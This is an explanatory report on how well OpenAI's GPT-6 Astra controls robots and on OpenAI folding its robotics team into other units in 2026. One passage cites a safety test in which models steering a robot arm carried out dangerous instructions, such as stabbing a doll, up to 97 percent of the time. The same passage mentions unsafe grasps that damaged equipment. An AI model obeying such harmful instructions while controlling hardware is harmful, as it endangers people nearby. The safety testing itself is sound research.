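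Suppose the gripper is 2 centimeters left of a block. The model moves it 2 centimeters right and 5 down, then closes it. If the next picture shows an empty gripper above the block, the model can try again a centimeter lower. Zhang and colleagues provided no ready-made "pick" or "place" command because that would have solved part of the task for the model.

A vision-language-action model (VLA), by contrast, learns its movements from recorded demonstrations. Google used 130,000 of them for its first VLA, RT-2. A VLA outputs its numbers without writing out reasoning first, so it can usually issue new commands many times a second. It does well on movements like those in its recordings but can fail on small changes. 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's overview of Astra's first 50 days, mentions that replacing a green cup with a red one could be enough to make a VLA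 fail. Astra works out each movement from general knowledge of objects and space, which takes far longer but doesn't require a recording of anything similar.

None of the evaluators trained Astra on robot data. Outside tests can't show whether OpenAI included any in the model's general training.

### A bridge, a bowl and a puzzle

The week after the release, Thijs Simonian, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, posted a video of Astra painting the Golden Gate Bridge. He had given it a reference picture, some brushes and a small robot arm called the SO-101. The arm costs about $150, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese report on the early experiments. Astra decided where to start and watched its progress through a camera. After each painting, it reviewed the pictures and adjusted the position and pressure of its strokes for the next one. The first bridge was a set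 of wobbly lines, but the towers and cables became clearer with each attempt. Williams shows five attempts, while 数智前线 reports four. Sam Altman reposted the video and asked for a painting of his own.

The improvement between attempts is interesting because Astra's weights stayed fixed and it had only its own observations to work from. Painting is a forgiving test of control, though, because the paper doesn't move while the model computes its next move, and placing a stroke a few millimeters off matters little.

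Robocurve, an independent evaluator, had already published test results on September 4. It connected Astra to two real YAM arms, with one camera above the table and one on each wrist, and ran each task 20 times. Astra put a red block into a bowl 19 times, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did so 8 times. Astra fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot twice.

With 20 trials, these results are compatible with true success rates of about 75 to almost 100 percent for the bowl and 1 to 32 percent for the puzzle, so luck can't explain the difference. 机器之心 reports that in many of the failures, Astra found the piece, gripped its knob and brought it to the slot, but couldn't get it in. The design of the loop probably contributes, because Astra gets a new picture only after a movement ends, and a picture barely shows an error of a millimeter. A person fitting a puzzle piece can feel it catch and wiggle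 it into place.

Robocurve's results also circulated under OpenAI's name. The address of the page that published them contains "openai", and *GPT-6 Astra Robots* (Blanco, 2026) attributes them to "OpenAI Robocurve", although 数智前线 describes Robocurve as a third party. People on X who discussed an "OpenAI robotics result" around November 1 were most likely referring to outside evaluations of Astra like this one, though it isn't certain which. The best-known result from inside OpenAI was Simonian's painting.

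### Knowing which tile, but not how to place it

Testing on real robots is slow, so most of the large studies used simulators. Zhang and colleagues ran Astra on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, with 50 trials of each. It succeeded in 22.5 percent of the 2,100 trials, a higher rate than any of the 40 specialized policies on the public ranking.

| Type of task | Astra (percent) | DM0.5, the best specialized policy overall (percent) |
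|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 31.0 | 2.1 |
| Generalization to new conditions | 30.5 | 11.0 |
| Memory | 38.7 | 47.4 |
| Long sequences | 8.3 | 19.5 |
| Precision | 4.0 | 16.8 |
| Average | 22.5 | 19.3 |

Astra arranged number tiles into the largest possible number in 60 percent of trials, and no specialized policy did so in more than 5 percent. It never inserted test tubes into a rack, which the best specialized policy did 59 percent of the time. In a mahjong task, Zhang and colleagues watched Astra pick out the correct tile from its own set, but it completed none of its 50 trials, while the best specialized policy completed 90 percent. When Astra built a tower, it knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one.

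Astra leads DM0.5 by only three points, and the comparison isn't quite fair because the researchers gave Astra a written description of each task and of the stages that earn points, which the specialized policies didn't receive. That advantage could account for the lead, but it is much less likely to account for the pattern in the table. It can't explain the improvement over OpenAI's previous generation, because GPT-5.5 had the same descriptions and software and succeeded in 0.9 percent of its trials.

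Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, obtained a similar 26.9 percent on RoboDojo with their own version of the loop. They also designed tasks that were easy to understand but required exact alignment, or turning and sliding an object at the same time. Astra's success rate on these tasks was 11.1 percent, which supports the view that its main difficulty is with movement rather than understanding.

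Astra did much better on RoboLab-120, a set of simulated tasks for a single arm. In *Astranomy*, a study by Nvidia researchers, it succeeded in 66.3 percent of trials by direct control, compared with 51.0 percent for the best specialized policy. Inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra reached 74.8 percent, according to 未尽研究's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026). Codex is a *harness*, software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns. It presumably helped by letting Astra write and run small programs, for example to calculate positions. Vague instructions made little difference to the results.

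Success rates can vary greatly with the choice of tasks. A team at the robot company Galbot reports in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) that Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 trials on ten RoboLab tasks. Most of these tasks required the arm to pick up a particular object and put it somewhere, which is what Astra does best.

On another test, *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) compares Astra, which saw one demonstration of each task, with eight policies trained on 6,600 demonstrations of the same tasks. Astra came third with 46.7 percent. The two policies ahead of it, at 55.3 and 49.2 percent, were both *world action models*, which learn to predict future images along with movements. OpenAI's earlier bet on video models therefore seems reasonable, though these two policies needed thousands of demonstrations to beat Astra.

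### Practice notes and ten times the steps

The highest figures come from *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a study of 12 simulated tests and 8 real robot configurations by a group under the Chinese AI company SenseTime. It reports 81.9 percent on RoboDojo, more than three times what Zhang and colleagues measured, but the researchers had changed two conditions.

Before the test, they let Astra study the demonstrations that developers normally use to train policies. Its weights stayed fixed, but it could prepare notes, sample movements, reference pictures and small programs, which it consulted during each trial. On four tasks from one test, this raised the success rate from 70.8 to 90.8 percent. The gain was largest when the test closely resembled the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues had found no overall benefit from showing Astra a single demonstration, perhaps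 because one example gave it much less information.

They also allowed Astra up to ten times the usual number of steps. On RoboDojo this roughly tripled its success rate, with the largest improvement on precision tasks. Astra often noticed that a movement had failed and tried something else, but the standard limit had cut these attempts short. Astra can therefore do some of the precision tasks it failed under that limit, but it often needs many attempts, which a simulator provides at no risk.

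### Supervising another policy

Astra is good at interpreting tasks but moves robots clumsily, and many VLAs have the opposite problem, so several groups combined the two. The Galbot team used π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, one of the startups OpenAI had invested in. π0.5 proposes the next 50 small steps. Astra checks the proposal and either lets the arm carry out the first 1 to 15 steps or substitutes a short correction.

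| Test | Astra alone | π0.5 alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten RoboDojo tasks (success, percent) | 26 | 16 | 48 |
| Ten RoboLab tasks (success, percent) | 98 | 36 | 92 |
| Ten tasks with five-fingered hands (score out of 100) | 17 | 44 | 62 |

On RoboDojo, Astra and π0.5 together did far better than either model alone, though the figure for π0.5 alone comes from published results rather than the same trials. π0.5 produced about 86 percent of the movement steps, so Astra improved the results with relatively few interventions. With the hands, Astra intervened most often after a missed grasp or a dropped object.

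On RoboLab, Astra did slightly better alone than with π0.5. RoboLab supplies no training data, so π0.5 had not been trained on its tasks, whereas for RoboDojo the researchers used a version trained on the test's own tasks. π0.5 seems to help little without such training, so anyone who wants the gain from combining the models on a new task may still have to collect demonstrations of it.

The Galbot team also tested Astra on turning objects within a hand, the skill OpenAI's first robotics team had spent years on. When controlling the hand directly, Astra had trouble coordinating the contacts between the fingers and the object. It did worse than policies trained for each task by reinforcement learning, the approach to robotics that OpenAI gave up in 2020.

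The SenseTime-led study shows that how two models share the work matters as much as which models are used. In the older arrangement, Astra named the next subgoal and the VLA carried it out unsupervised, so Astra could not stop a bad movement before it happened. The pair succeeded in 5.83 percent of trials. The researchers then had the VLA propose four possible movements and Astra review them before the arm moved. Success rose to 25.83 percent, 数智前线 reports, with no new demonstrations or retraining.

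### Writing and repairing the control program

Astra can also write a program that controls the robot, and Nvidia's ASPIRE is built around this idea. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 describes how it works in *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026). The model writes the program using existing tools that recognize objects, suggest grasps and plan paths. The robot runs the program and records each tool's output. After a failure, the model searches the record for the cause, such as a misidentified object or an unreachable grasp, changes the code and runs it again. When a correction works, ASPIRE stores it in a library of skills for later tasks.

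For example, after the robot fails to pick up a can from the floor, the model can record that the robot should stand 0.45 meters away and use a more elaborate path planner. The library held more than 90 such skills by October. ASPIRE succeeded on 31 percent of long tasks it had not seen before using these skills, compared with 4 percent for an earlier method.

Nvidia had originally run ASPIRE on Claude Opus 4.6. When the team switched to Astra on its release day, success on the 80 tasks of the simulated test LIBERO-Pro reached 99 percent overnight. ASPIRE also completed seven selected tasks from one other test and two from BEHAVIOR-1K every time. BEHAVIOR, with its long household chores, was among the tests on which the SenseTime-led study found the lowest success rates, so success on two selected tasks is weak evidence of how ASPIRE would do on the rest.

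Jim Fan, who heads Nvidia's robotics research, calls the pattern a "Physical Bitter Lesson", after Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson". The essay argues that general methods that use more computing tend to beat specialized ones. The LIBERO-Pro result is good evidence for a version of this, since the team replaced the model and left the rest of the system largely unchanged. But the system still included grasp and path-planning tools, which handle much of what Astra does badly when it controls the robot directly.

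Direct control did better than a conventional program in a small test on a real robot. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes experiments at Toloka, which sells data for training AI. A robot with two arms had to pick up a named object from among three and put it into the correct one of two containers. A conventional program written by Astra succeeded in 30 percent of 20 scenes, and direct control in 90 percent. The program failed almost every time on oddly shaped objects such as clamps, because Astra had to anticipate every case when writing it. ASPIRE's cycle of failing and repairing would presumably have fixed some of those errors, but each repair requires another run, and runs are much cheaper in a simulator.

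Astra can also do a robotics researcher's job of training a policy. Zhu Wentao, a professor at the Eastern Institute of Technology in Ningbo, told 数智前线 that after a student gave Astra a single instruction, it worked on its own in a simulator for a day and a half and produced a policy that makes a robot hand spin a pen. Astra did not have to get the policy to work on a physical hand, which had been the hardest part of the Dactyl project.

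### Eighteen seconds per decision

In the Astranomy tests, Astra took 18.56 seconds on average to choose one movement by direct control. If a task needs 40 decisions, the thinking alone takes

40 × 18.56 s = 742 s

or a little more than 12 minutes. Many of the videos that people share online run at 16 or 32 times actual speed, according to 数智前线. Chen Boyuan, founder of a robotics startup, said that picking up a cup could take Astra 40 minutes to an hour.

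The difference is greater for anything that needs continuous control. A controller that runs 50 times a second would need 928 commands in the time Astra takes to choose one. If Astra had to choose every command, one second of movement would take about 15 and a half minutes.

Someone tried this with a simulated four-legged robot. 机器之心 reports that 250 decisions produced about five seconds of walking, and that the simulation had to pause while Astra made each decision. In the Galbot team's walking experiment, a 30-second run also took 250 decisions, which averaged 39.86 seconds each and took more than two and three-quarter hours in total. None of the five attempts reached the goal.

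The delay is only a nuisance when the target is a block on a table, because the block stays where it is while conventional software moves the joints smoothly toward each target. An object on a conveyor belt has moved on by the time the arm arrives, and Zhang and colleagues saw Astra miss a moving target this way. Factories also set time limits for tasks. 数智前线 reports that a BMW plant allows 37 seconds to load a part, which is enough time for Astra to make one decision and almost finish a second one.

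Part of the delay may be avoidable. Xu Huazhe, a roboticist at Tsinghua University, observed that Astra reasons for about as long about simple movements as about difficult ones. People don't think about every centimeter of a reach, and a model that reasoned only when something unexpected happened could save much of this time.

### From 94 cents to 55 dollars

The reported costs vary even more than the success rates.

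| Test | What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Robocurve, real arms | One run with Astra | $0.94 |
| Toropov, real robot | One attempt by direct control | about $5 |
| ASPIRE, simulator | One task with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | about $12 |
| Astranomy, simulator | One attempt, with Astra checking a VLA | $17.72 |
| SenseTime-led study | Putting a pen into a holder | $55 |

Robocurve's figure comes from Blanco, who gives $2.12 for the same test with Fable 5.1. The pen took Astra more than four hours.

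Companies charge for models by the *token*, a small piece of text or image that the model reads or writes. In the Galbot team's 50 RoboDojo trials, direct control used 1.132 billion tokens, or about 23 million per trial. Checking π0.5's proposals used about 12 million per trial. At the SenseTime-led study's estimate of roughly a dollar per million tokens, these trials would cost about $23 and $12 each. About 98 percent of the tokens in that study's own runs were repeated input, which providers store and charge less for. The input probably repeats because the model receives the conversation so far again with every new decision, which would make a long task cost more per step than a short one.

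$55 is too much to pay to have a pen put away. The comparison is more favorable to GPT-6 Astra when a robot has to do a task only a few times, because a developer who trains a VLA has to pay for demonstrations before the robot does anything useful. In a factory that repeats one movement thousands of times a day, a VLA specialized for the task is much cheaper.

### Real robots don't wait

The published tests on physical robots are smaller than the simulated ones, and their results are hard to summarize in one number.

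| Test on real robots | Success with Astra |
|---|---|
| Robocurve, block into a bowl | 95 percent |
| Toropov, named object into the correct container | 90 percent |
| Zhou and colleagues, simple and constrained tasks | 40 percent |
| XDOF, 16 tasks for two arms | 20 percent |
| Robocurve, puzzle piece into its slot | 10 percent |

Most of the spread in results comes from the choice of tasks. Astra can reliably recognize an object, pick it up and release it where there is plenty of room. XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, included knots, towels and tools in its test, and the success rate fell to a fifth.

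Simulated tests hide some of Astra's weaknesses. The simulator can pause while the model reasons, so a delay that would ruin a real attempt has no effect. In many setups the simulator also determines whether the task is complete, and Zhou and colleagues gave Astra a tool for checking this. There is no such tool in a real kitchen, and Astra is often wrong about whether it has finished. The Galbot team saw it report success when an egg that was supposed to stand upright was lying on its side.

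The SenseTime-led study found that the methods behind its best simulated results were hard to use on real robots, because extra attempts wear out the hardware and mistakes can be irreversible. Demonstrations for Astra to study are also expensive to record, a milder form of the data shortage that Wojciech Zaremba had given as the reason for ending the first team. The study concludes that Astra is mostly competent at controlling robots but not yet practical to use, and the evidence supports this.

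The simulated results are more trustworthy than Dactyl's in one respect. None of the evaluators had trained Astra's weights in the test simulators, so Astra was less likely to depend on the simulators' quirks. It also worked without retraining on a wide range of real hardware, including single and double arms, robot hands, a wheeled machine and a humanoid, though a separate fast controller handled the humanoid's walking.

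Mistakes with a real arm can also do damage. Zhang and colleagues report that unsafe movements damaged equipment in their trials, and Zhou and colleagues saw Astra choose unsafe grasps. Another danger is that the model will obey harmful instructions. *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* (Leong, 2026) describes a safety test in which leading models controlling a robot arm carried out dangerous tasks up to 97 percent of the time. Better precision would reduce accidents, but it would make a model more dangerous when it obeys harmful instructions.

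### Are the limits temporary?

Precision has since improved. In November, XDOF repeated its test on physical robots with GPT-6.2 Astra, running 30 trials of each task, and the success rate rose to 41.2 percent from 19.6 percent two months earlier. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done before in XDOF's test. Earlier models had failed the T-shirt task in all 143 valid trials. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), XDOF expects models to master the whole test soon.

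*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that ranks robot policies, found the same trend across several tests. The share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent in the year to August 2026, then to 43 percent by November. On precision tasks, Playground measured no progress in that year and a large jump in the following three months. Language models now hold the top two places in its ranking. Playground also notes that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

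By October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was slightly ahead of Astra on Nvidia's simulated tests, according to Fan. On November 25, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced a test in which models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practices a task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. This tests learning from experience better than repeating the same scene would.

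Touch sensing may also help. A group at Tsinghua University converted readings from a gripper's touch sensors into images and gave them to Astra with camera images and a few demonstrations. Astra's average success rate on a simulated test rose from 76.3 to 93.8 percent, 数智前线 reports. Its success rate at pulling out a key rose from 30 to 90 percent, because Astra could use the touch images to determine in which direction the key was stuck. If touch helps as much with a puzzle piece, some of Astra's trouble with precision comes from missing information.

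Cost will probably fall as well. *JustRUA* (2026), a controlled study of robot control with GPT-6, cites a paper whose title claims a 14 percent higher success rate for Astra with 65 percent fewer tokens. Even at a third of the price, the pen task would cost about $19.

Speed looks like the hardest limit to overcome. To choose a target once a second, a model would have to be about 19 times faster than Astra was in Nvidia's tests. That would be enough for many household tasks, with conventional software moving the joints in between. To issue 50 commands a second, it would have to be more than 900 times faster. Robot models have made large gains in speed before. The biggest version of RT-2 issued one to three commands a second in 2023, and Figure's Helix reached 200 less than two years later. But Helix relied on its second, smaller network to do so, which is a reason to combine models rather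 than use one for everything. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that a robot would probably need a small model of its own even if Astra were faster, since Astra is far too large to run on board and the internet connection may fail.

Researchers and company founders disagreed about what the results meant. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Williams that Astra was "not very useful" at present, but that its abilities had "kind of shocked people". Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thought a single large model might eventually do both the reasoning and the movement. Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, predicted that GPT-7 might solve the whole problem of robot intelligence in 2027. Jia Peng, a cofounder of another robotics company, expected such models to start doing productive work in three to five years.

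At IROS, a large robotics conference held in Pittsburgh around the beginning of October, someone asked more than 100 researchers what they thought of Astra. About a third said that robotics research was over, according to an investor quoted by 数智前线. The largest group saw general-purpose models as a tool. The poll was informal and took place a month after a surprising release, so it reflects mood more than evidence. But the results available by then already supported the largest group's view. Astra had made the most progress on tasks where a robot has to understand what someone wants, and the best results on difficult movements came from systems that paired it with a trained policy or conventional planning software.

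## The standalone team is dissolved (November 2026)

On November 13, 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI no longer had a separate robotics team. OpenAI had not announced the change, but confirmed it when the magazine asked. According to Shao, the robotics researchers joined the main research team under Mark Chen, the chief research officer. The applied robotics and hardware teams moved to Applied, which turns OpenAI's models into products and reports to President Greg Brockman.

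A spokesperson told Shao that robotics remained a core part of OpenAI's long-term vision. The company said it had made the change to speed up its work on robots and still meant to bring general-purpose robots into the world.

### An empty booth in Austin

Shao also reported that OpenAI's booth was empty at CoRL, a leading academic conference on robot learning held in Austin that week. The conference's app and floor plan showed OpenAI at booth 208, but the booth had no OpenAI logo. Shao concluded that the reorganization must be recent, because OpenAI had already registered for the conference.

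That is reasonable, but companies usually book such booths months ahead, so the booking doesn't narrow down the date much. OpenAI gave neither an exact date nor the number of people affected, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026) points out. In September the company was still advertising 27 robotics positions. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had heard about the reorganization before speaking to Fortune. So OpenAI probably made the change in October or early November.

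The booth is weak evidence of anything else. OpenAI might have left it empty because it had lost interest in robots, or because its robotics staff had just changed departments and nobody was left in charge of it. Aditya Ramesh had led OpenAI Robotics since its public debut in May, and his current role is also unclear.

### Why the researchers joined the main research team

At the start of 2026, OpenAI's researchers had expected to build their robotics work on video models such as Sora. 宋 describes this plan in more detail than OpenAI has, but gives no source for the detail. In 宋's account, video models would first build up physical intuition, and OpenAI would then *distill* it into a robot policy by training the policy to imitate what the larger model had learned. If this is right, GPT-6 Astra upset the plan so thoroughly because it moved robot arms without the separate policy that the plan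 was supposed to produce.

OpenAI told Shao that it broke up the team because of this discovery and placed the researchers with the people who develop its general models. The test results published by then only partly support the decision. Astra had beaten specialized policies on several simulated tests, but it was slow and clumsy, and the specialized policies sometimes performed poorly themselves. Techkoll's *OpenAI upplöser sitt robotteam för andra gången* (2026) describes StationeryBench, a test in which two robot arms handle office supplies. Astra completed 7 of 100 attempts, and MolmoAct2, a robot model from the research institute Ai2, completed none.

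A better argument for the merger is that general models were improving quickly. On November 9, Anthropic published robot results for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2. 凤凰网 reports that the model succeeded in 64.9 percent of trials on the simulated RoboDojo test, compared with 27.6 percent for its predecessor and 29.8 percent for Astra with the same software. If a team had started training its own robot model in September, the score it had to beat would have more than doubled by November.

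Researchers who work alongside the developers of a general model can also influence what it learns. For example, they could add robot tasks to its reinforcement learning or train it to reason less about easy movements, which would reduce one of Astra's worst delays. A separate team usually gets the finished model and has to work around its behavior. OpenAI has not said that it plans either change.

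Shi told Shao that OpenAI probably regarded robotics as "no longer a special problem". In this view, controlling a robot is another application of general intelligence, like the coding and legal tools that companies already build on frontier models. This is an outsider's interpretation, but OpenAI gave much the same explanation.

The comparison with coding fits how OpenAI divided the staff. A company that sells a coding tool needs researchers to make the general model better at programming and a product team to build the tool, and OpenAI split its roboticists the same way. The comparison is weaker for data. The internet is full of code, and a computer can often check in seconds whether a program works, while checking a robot's grasp requires a real arm or a simulator that someone has built.

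Robotics could also stop needing special methods but still need its own data. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robots to be trained the way language models are, with large-scale pretraining by imitation and then reinforcement learning in simulation. The training would be familiar to anyone who works on GPT, but someone would still have to record the demonstrations and reproduce real scenes in a simulator. If Vedder is right, OpenAI had good reason to merge the researchers, but closing the San Francisco laboratory would be a mistake.

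### Was the team disbanded?

Fortune reported in its headline that OpenAI had disbanded its robotics team. David Schnurr, an OpenAI engineer, replied on X that the company was still working on robotics and had 15 robotics positions open, according to 智东西's Chinese report *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队* (2026). His reply is consistent with the headline, which was about an organizational unit, and Fortune's article also reported that the robotics work would continue.

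As 智东西 notes, fifteen openings are not many for a company that was advertising more than 800. Business Insider had counted 27 in September, but the drop is poor evidence of a cutback, because OpenAI may have filled or withdrawn some of those openings, or the two counts may have included different jobs.

On November 14, 凤凰网 found openings on OpenAI's website for work on onboard computing, control software, motors and actuators. A company that meant to supply only the model would hardly need its own motor engineers. But job postings can stay online for weeks after plans change, so the openings show only that OpenAI had not visibly canceled its hardware work.

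Another user asked Schnurr whether OpenAI intended to have Astra control robots directly, and got no answer. The reorganization is compatible with OpenAI using its general model as it is, or with its main research team training a smaller, faster robot model from it.

Reporters had used "disbanded" in this sense before. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* concerns a group whose seven members all moved to other teams in the company. But Wojciech Zaremba had also used "disbanded" for the first robotics team, whose research OpenAI stopped altogether. Reports that count the two events together, as Techkoll's headline does, are correct about the organizational change but make the second event sound more final than OpenAI's account does. "Merged" fairly describes what happened to the researchers but not to the team as a whole, since the researchers and the hardware engineers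 now work in different parts of the company.

### Losses and a share listing

The main alternative explanation is financial. Shao writes that OpenAI was under pressure to reduce its losses while it tried to close a funding round and prepared for a possible share listing in early 2027. It reportedly had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its most recent quarter, which 宋 identifies as an adjusted loss for the third quarter of 2026. Adjusted figures often exclude expenses such as shares given to employees, so the full loss may have been larger.

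Robotics can account for only a small part of the $10.9 billion quarterly loss, which is about $118 million a day. If the program employed 300 people at an average cost of $1 million a year each, its annual payroll would be $300 million, or about two and a half days of losses. The $1 million figure is probably high, since many of the employees were data collectors. Computing could add a great deal, especially for training video models, but OpenAI has not published what it spent on robotics. Dissolving the team also doesn't save the salaries of people OpenAI keeps.

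Any savings from the reorganization would probably come from avoiding future costs. OpenAI no longer has to pay for a separate large robot model that might be out of date by the time it is finished. As 凤凰网 points out, robotics research can now share the results of training the core models. OpenAI also has reason to look focused because it is about to show its accounts to investors, and a robotics team without a product doesn't help with that.

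The timing fits the technical explanation better. OpenAI was already under pressure to drop side projects when it closed Sora in March, yet it moved Sora's researchers into robotics. Shao dates Altman's instruction about "side quests" even earlier, to 2025, so robotics had grown for months after management began looking for things to cut. The new development was Astra's release in September, although the funding round and the approaching listing may have added to the pressure around the same time.

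宋 suggests that both reasons contributed, because Astra gave OpenAI grounds to reconsider a separate team and rising expenses made the question more urgent. This is the most plausible account. Astra's robot control was still slow and unreliable in the fall, and a company with plenty of money could have kept the team for another year to see whether these limits were temporary. Without Astra, saving the same money would have meant giving up robots, as OpenAI had done in 2020.

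Direct control also moves some of the cost from development to use. In Nvidia's simulated tests, Astra cost $1.96 per attempt when it controlled the robot directly and $36.40 when it worked inside Codex, according to Techkoll. A specialized model is expensive to develop but can run on the robot's own computer for little more than the cost of electricity.

### What the hardware and the laboratories could reveal

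OpenAI's spending on hardware should help show whether it dissolved the team mainly for technical reasons or mainly to save money. A general model that controls robots makes a separate robot model unnecessary, but the robots still need motors, joints and hands. If the reasons were mainly technical, OpenAI should keep designing these parts and select suppliers by March 2027, as planned. If the aim was mainly to save money, hardware is an obvious place to cut because it is expensive and earns nothing yet.

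If OpenAI shrinks its data laboratory, it might be saving money, or it might need fewer recordings because its general model can handle new tasks without them. It would be clearer evidence if OpenAI filled the warehouse it leased in Richmond with people who steer robot arms. That would probably mean it had decided to train its general models on robot data, rather than just use the merger to wind the work down.

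By mid-November, OpenAI had not disclosed how it would divide the budget, staff and computing power, or whether it would change the laboratory or its prototype projects, 凤凰网 reported. The site suggested that the laboratory and the hardware group could now test general models on real robots.

Testing alone would not keep OpenAI's 100 data collectors busy, though. XDOF's November test of GPT-6.2 Astra had 480 trials. If each trial took an hour, ten operators could finish them in six working days. OpenAI could run many such tests with a fraction of its data collectors, and would not need a second site.

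OpenAI presented Astra in September as a model for work on computers. Evidence of how well it controlled robots came only after the release, from an OpenAI employee and outside researchers. If roboticists now help to train the company's general models, future model announcements should start to include robot tests next to the coding and science results, as Anthropic's already do.

### What still needs specialists

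Fortune also asked for views from outside the company. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, said that companies with robots on factory floors collect data about those particular sites that general datasets can't reproduce (paraphrased in O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*).

Tedrake's point applies, for example, to a factory robot that puts brackets into a bin. It will have to handle one supplier's slightly oily brackets, a bin with a bent edge, and glare from a lamp every afternoon. None of this is on the internet, and a company can learn it only by having robots in that factory. Each problem the company fixes makes its robots a little more reliable there, and a better general model from OpenAI would not automatically include that knowledge.

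This is a strong argument for robot companies but a weaker one against OpenAI's reorganization, because a standalone team in San Francisco would not have had data from other companies' factories either. 凤凰网 describes robot makers taking the general model from outside and training the movements on data from their own machines and customers. OpenAI could supply such companies without a robotics team of its own. But OpenAI also says it will build a humanoid, and if it wants to sell one, it will need the kind of experience Tedrake described.

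The other objection is about speed and reliability, the reasons Zeyu Shen had given for keeping a small model on the robot. O'Shei thinks cloud models are suitable for task planning but not for controlling industrial machines, whose safety functions have to keep working when the network fails.

Two days before Fortune's report, the video-generation company Runway released Praxis-1, a compact robot model that anyone can download and that can run on a robot's built-in computer. Praxis-1 succeeded in 46.2 percent of trials on the simulated RoboLab-120 test, compared with 66.3 percent for Astra under direct control, though Techkoll warns that the two figures come from different setups. Runway built Praxis-1 on the same video pretraining as its world models, so Runway was still pursuing an approach much like the one OpenAI had just abandoned.

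The best reply is that a general model can write or train the program that controls the robot instead of sending every command itself. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) calls this "agentic robotics" and describes it as one of the main trends at CoRL. A frontier model writes readable code for the robot, and the code runs at full speed, with or without a connection. Astra had already trained a policy for a simulated hand on its own. On this view, the fast controller remains, but specialists would do less of the work to build it.

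Tasks that require precise contact are harder to hand over to general models. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, observed in November that the best of these models still tend to get stuck in the last few millimeters when a robot has to plug parts together, though he had said in October that his biggest mistake of the past decade or more was not believing in AI enough. Nvidia used reinforcement learning on real robots for such tasks, and its robots plugged in cables in 94 percent of trials and chargers in 96 percent, 凤凰网 reports. General models may catch up, but in November a company that needed a robot to plug in a cable still had good reason to train a policy for that task.

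People who work on robot models in China similarly told 宋 that GPT was helpful but very far from being able to replace models trained for robots.

There is no comparable reply for the hardware itself. Astra can draw a gearbox, but OpenAI still needs people to build one, test it and find out why it broke. It kept those people but put them in a different organization from the researchers. In May, Altman said the program was based on hardware and machine-learning researchers designing their parts together. They can still do so across departments, but Chen is now responsible for one group and Brockman for the other, so a disagreement about which sensors to use has to go much higher before someone can settle it. This separation is the hardest of the changes to reconcile with the aim of building robots faster.

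### Rivals that still train robot models

Google DeepMind develops Gemini, so it had at least as much reason as OpenAI to rely on a general model, but it chose to use general and specialized models together. On November 10, it presented an experiment in which Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, sorted parts in Mercedes-Benz plants in Germany and Hungary. The robot took metal brackets from bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed them. It succeeded 96 percent of the time.

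Google divided the work between several models, according to 凤凰网. Gemini Robotics ER tracked the production process and estimated how far the task had progressed. Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Google had trained on robot movements, controlled the arms and hands. Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, helped to build the simulated training environments and analyze failures. Google thus still saw a use for a separate model to control movement, even though it had a strong general model of its own. It has not published how often the system breaks down over longer periods or what it costs to run, so the experiment doesn't show that the robot would be worth its price.

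Google's choice weakens the idea that technical progress forced OpenAI to dissolve the team. But that choice was about how to design models more than how to organize teams. OpenAI's researchers could build a similar pair of models within the main research team, perhaps more easily.

Figure, OpenAI's former partner, is spending more. It has agreed with the computing company Nscale on a plan to use up to 100,000 graphics processors to train robot models, 宋 reports. Zaremba had said of OpenAI's first robotics team that the company would probably have continued the work if it had been a robotics company. Figure is one, and has no other business. NEURA, a German robot maker, announced financing of up to $1.4 billion during the months when OpenAI Robotics was publicly known. Wang is enthusiastic about general models but still has Unitree train its own.

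智东西 expects investors to doubt companies whose main product is a robot "brain" and to prefer those with robots at work and data from real sites. Physical Intelligence, which OpenAI helped finance in 2024, is one of the companies more exposed to that doubt.

Other language-model developers have since moved toward robots. DeepSeek had already bought shares worth about 141 million yuan (roughly $21 million) in Unitree's stock-market listing. In December, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese AI company, were competing with Google DeepMind to build the "brain" for humanoid robots, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news page *Robotics & physical AI*. Both companies are known for general-purpose models rather than robots, as OpenAI was when it signed its agreement with Figure in 2024.
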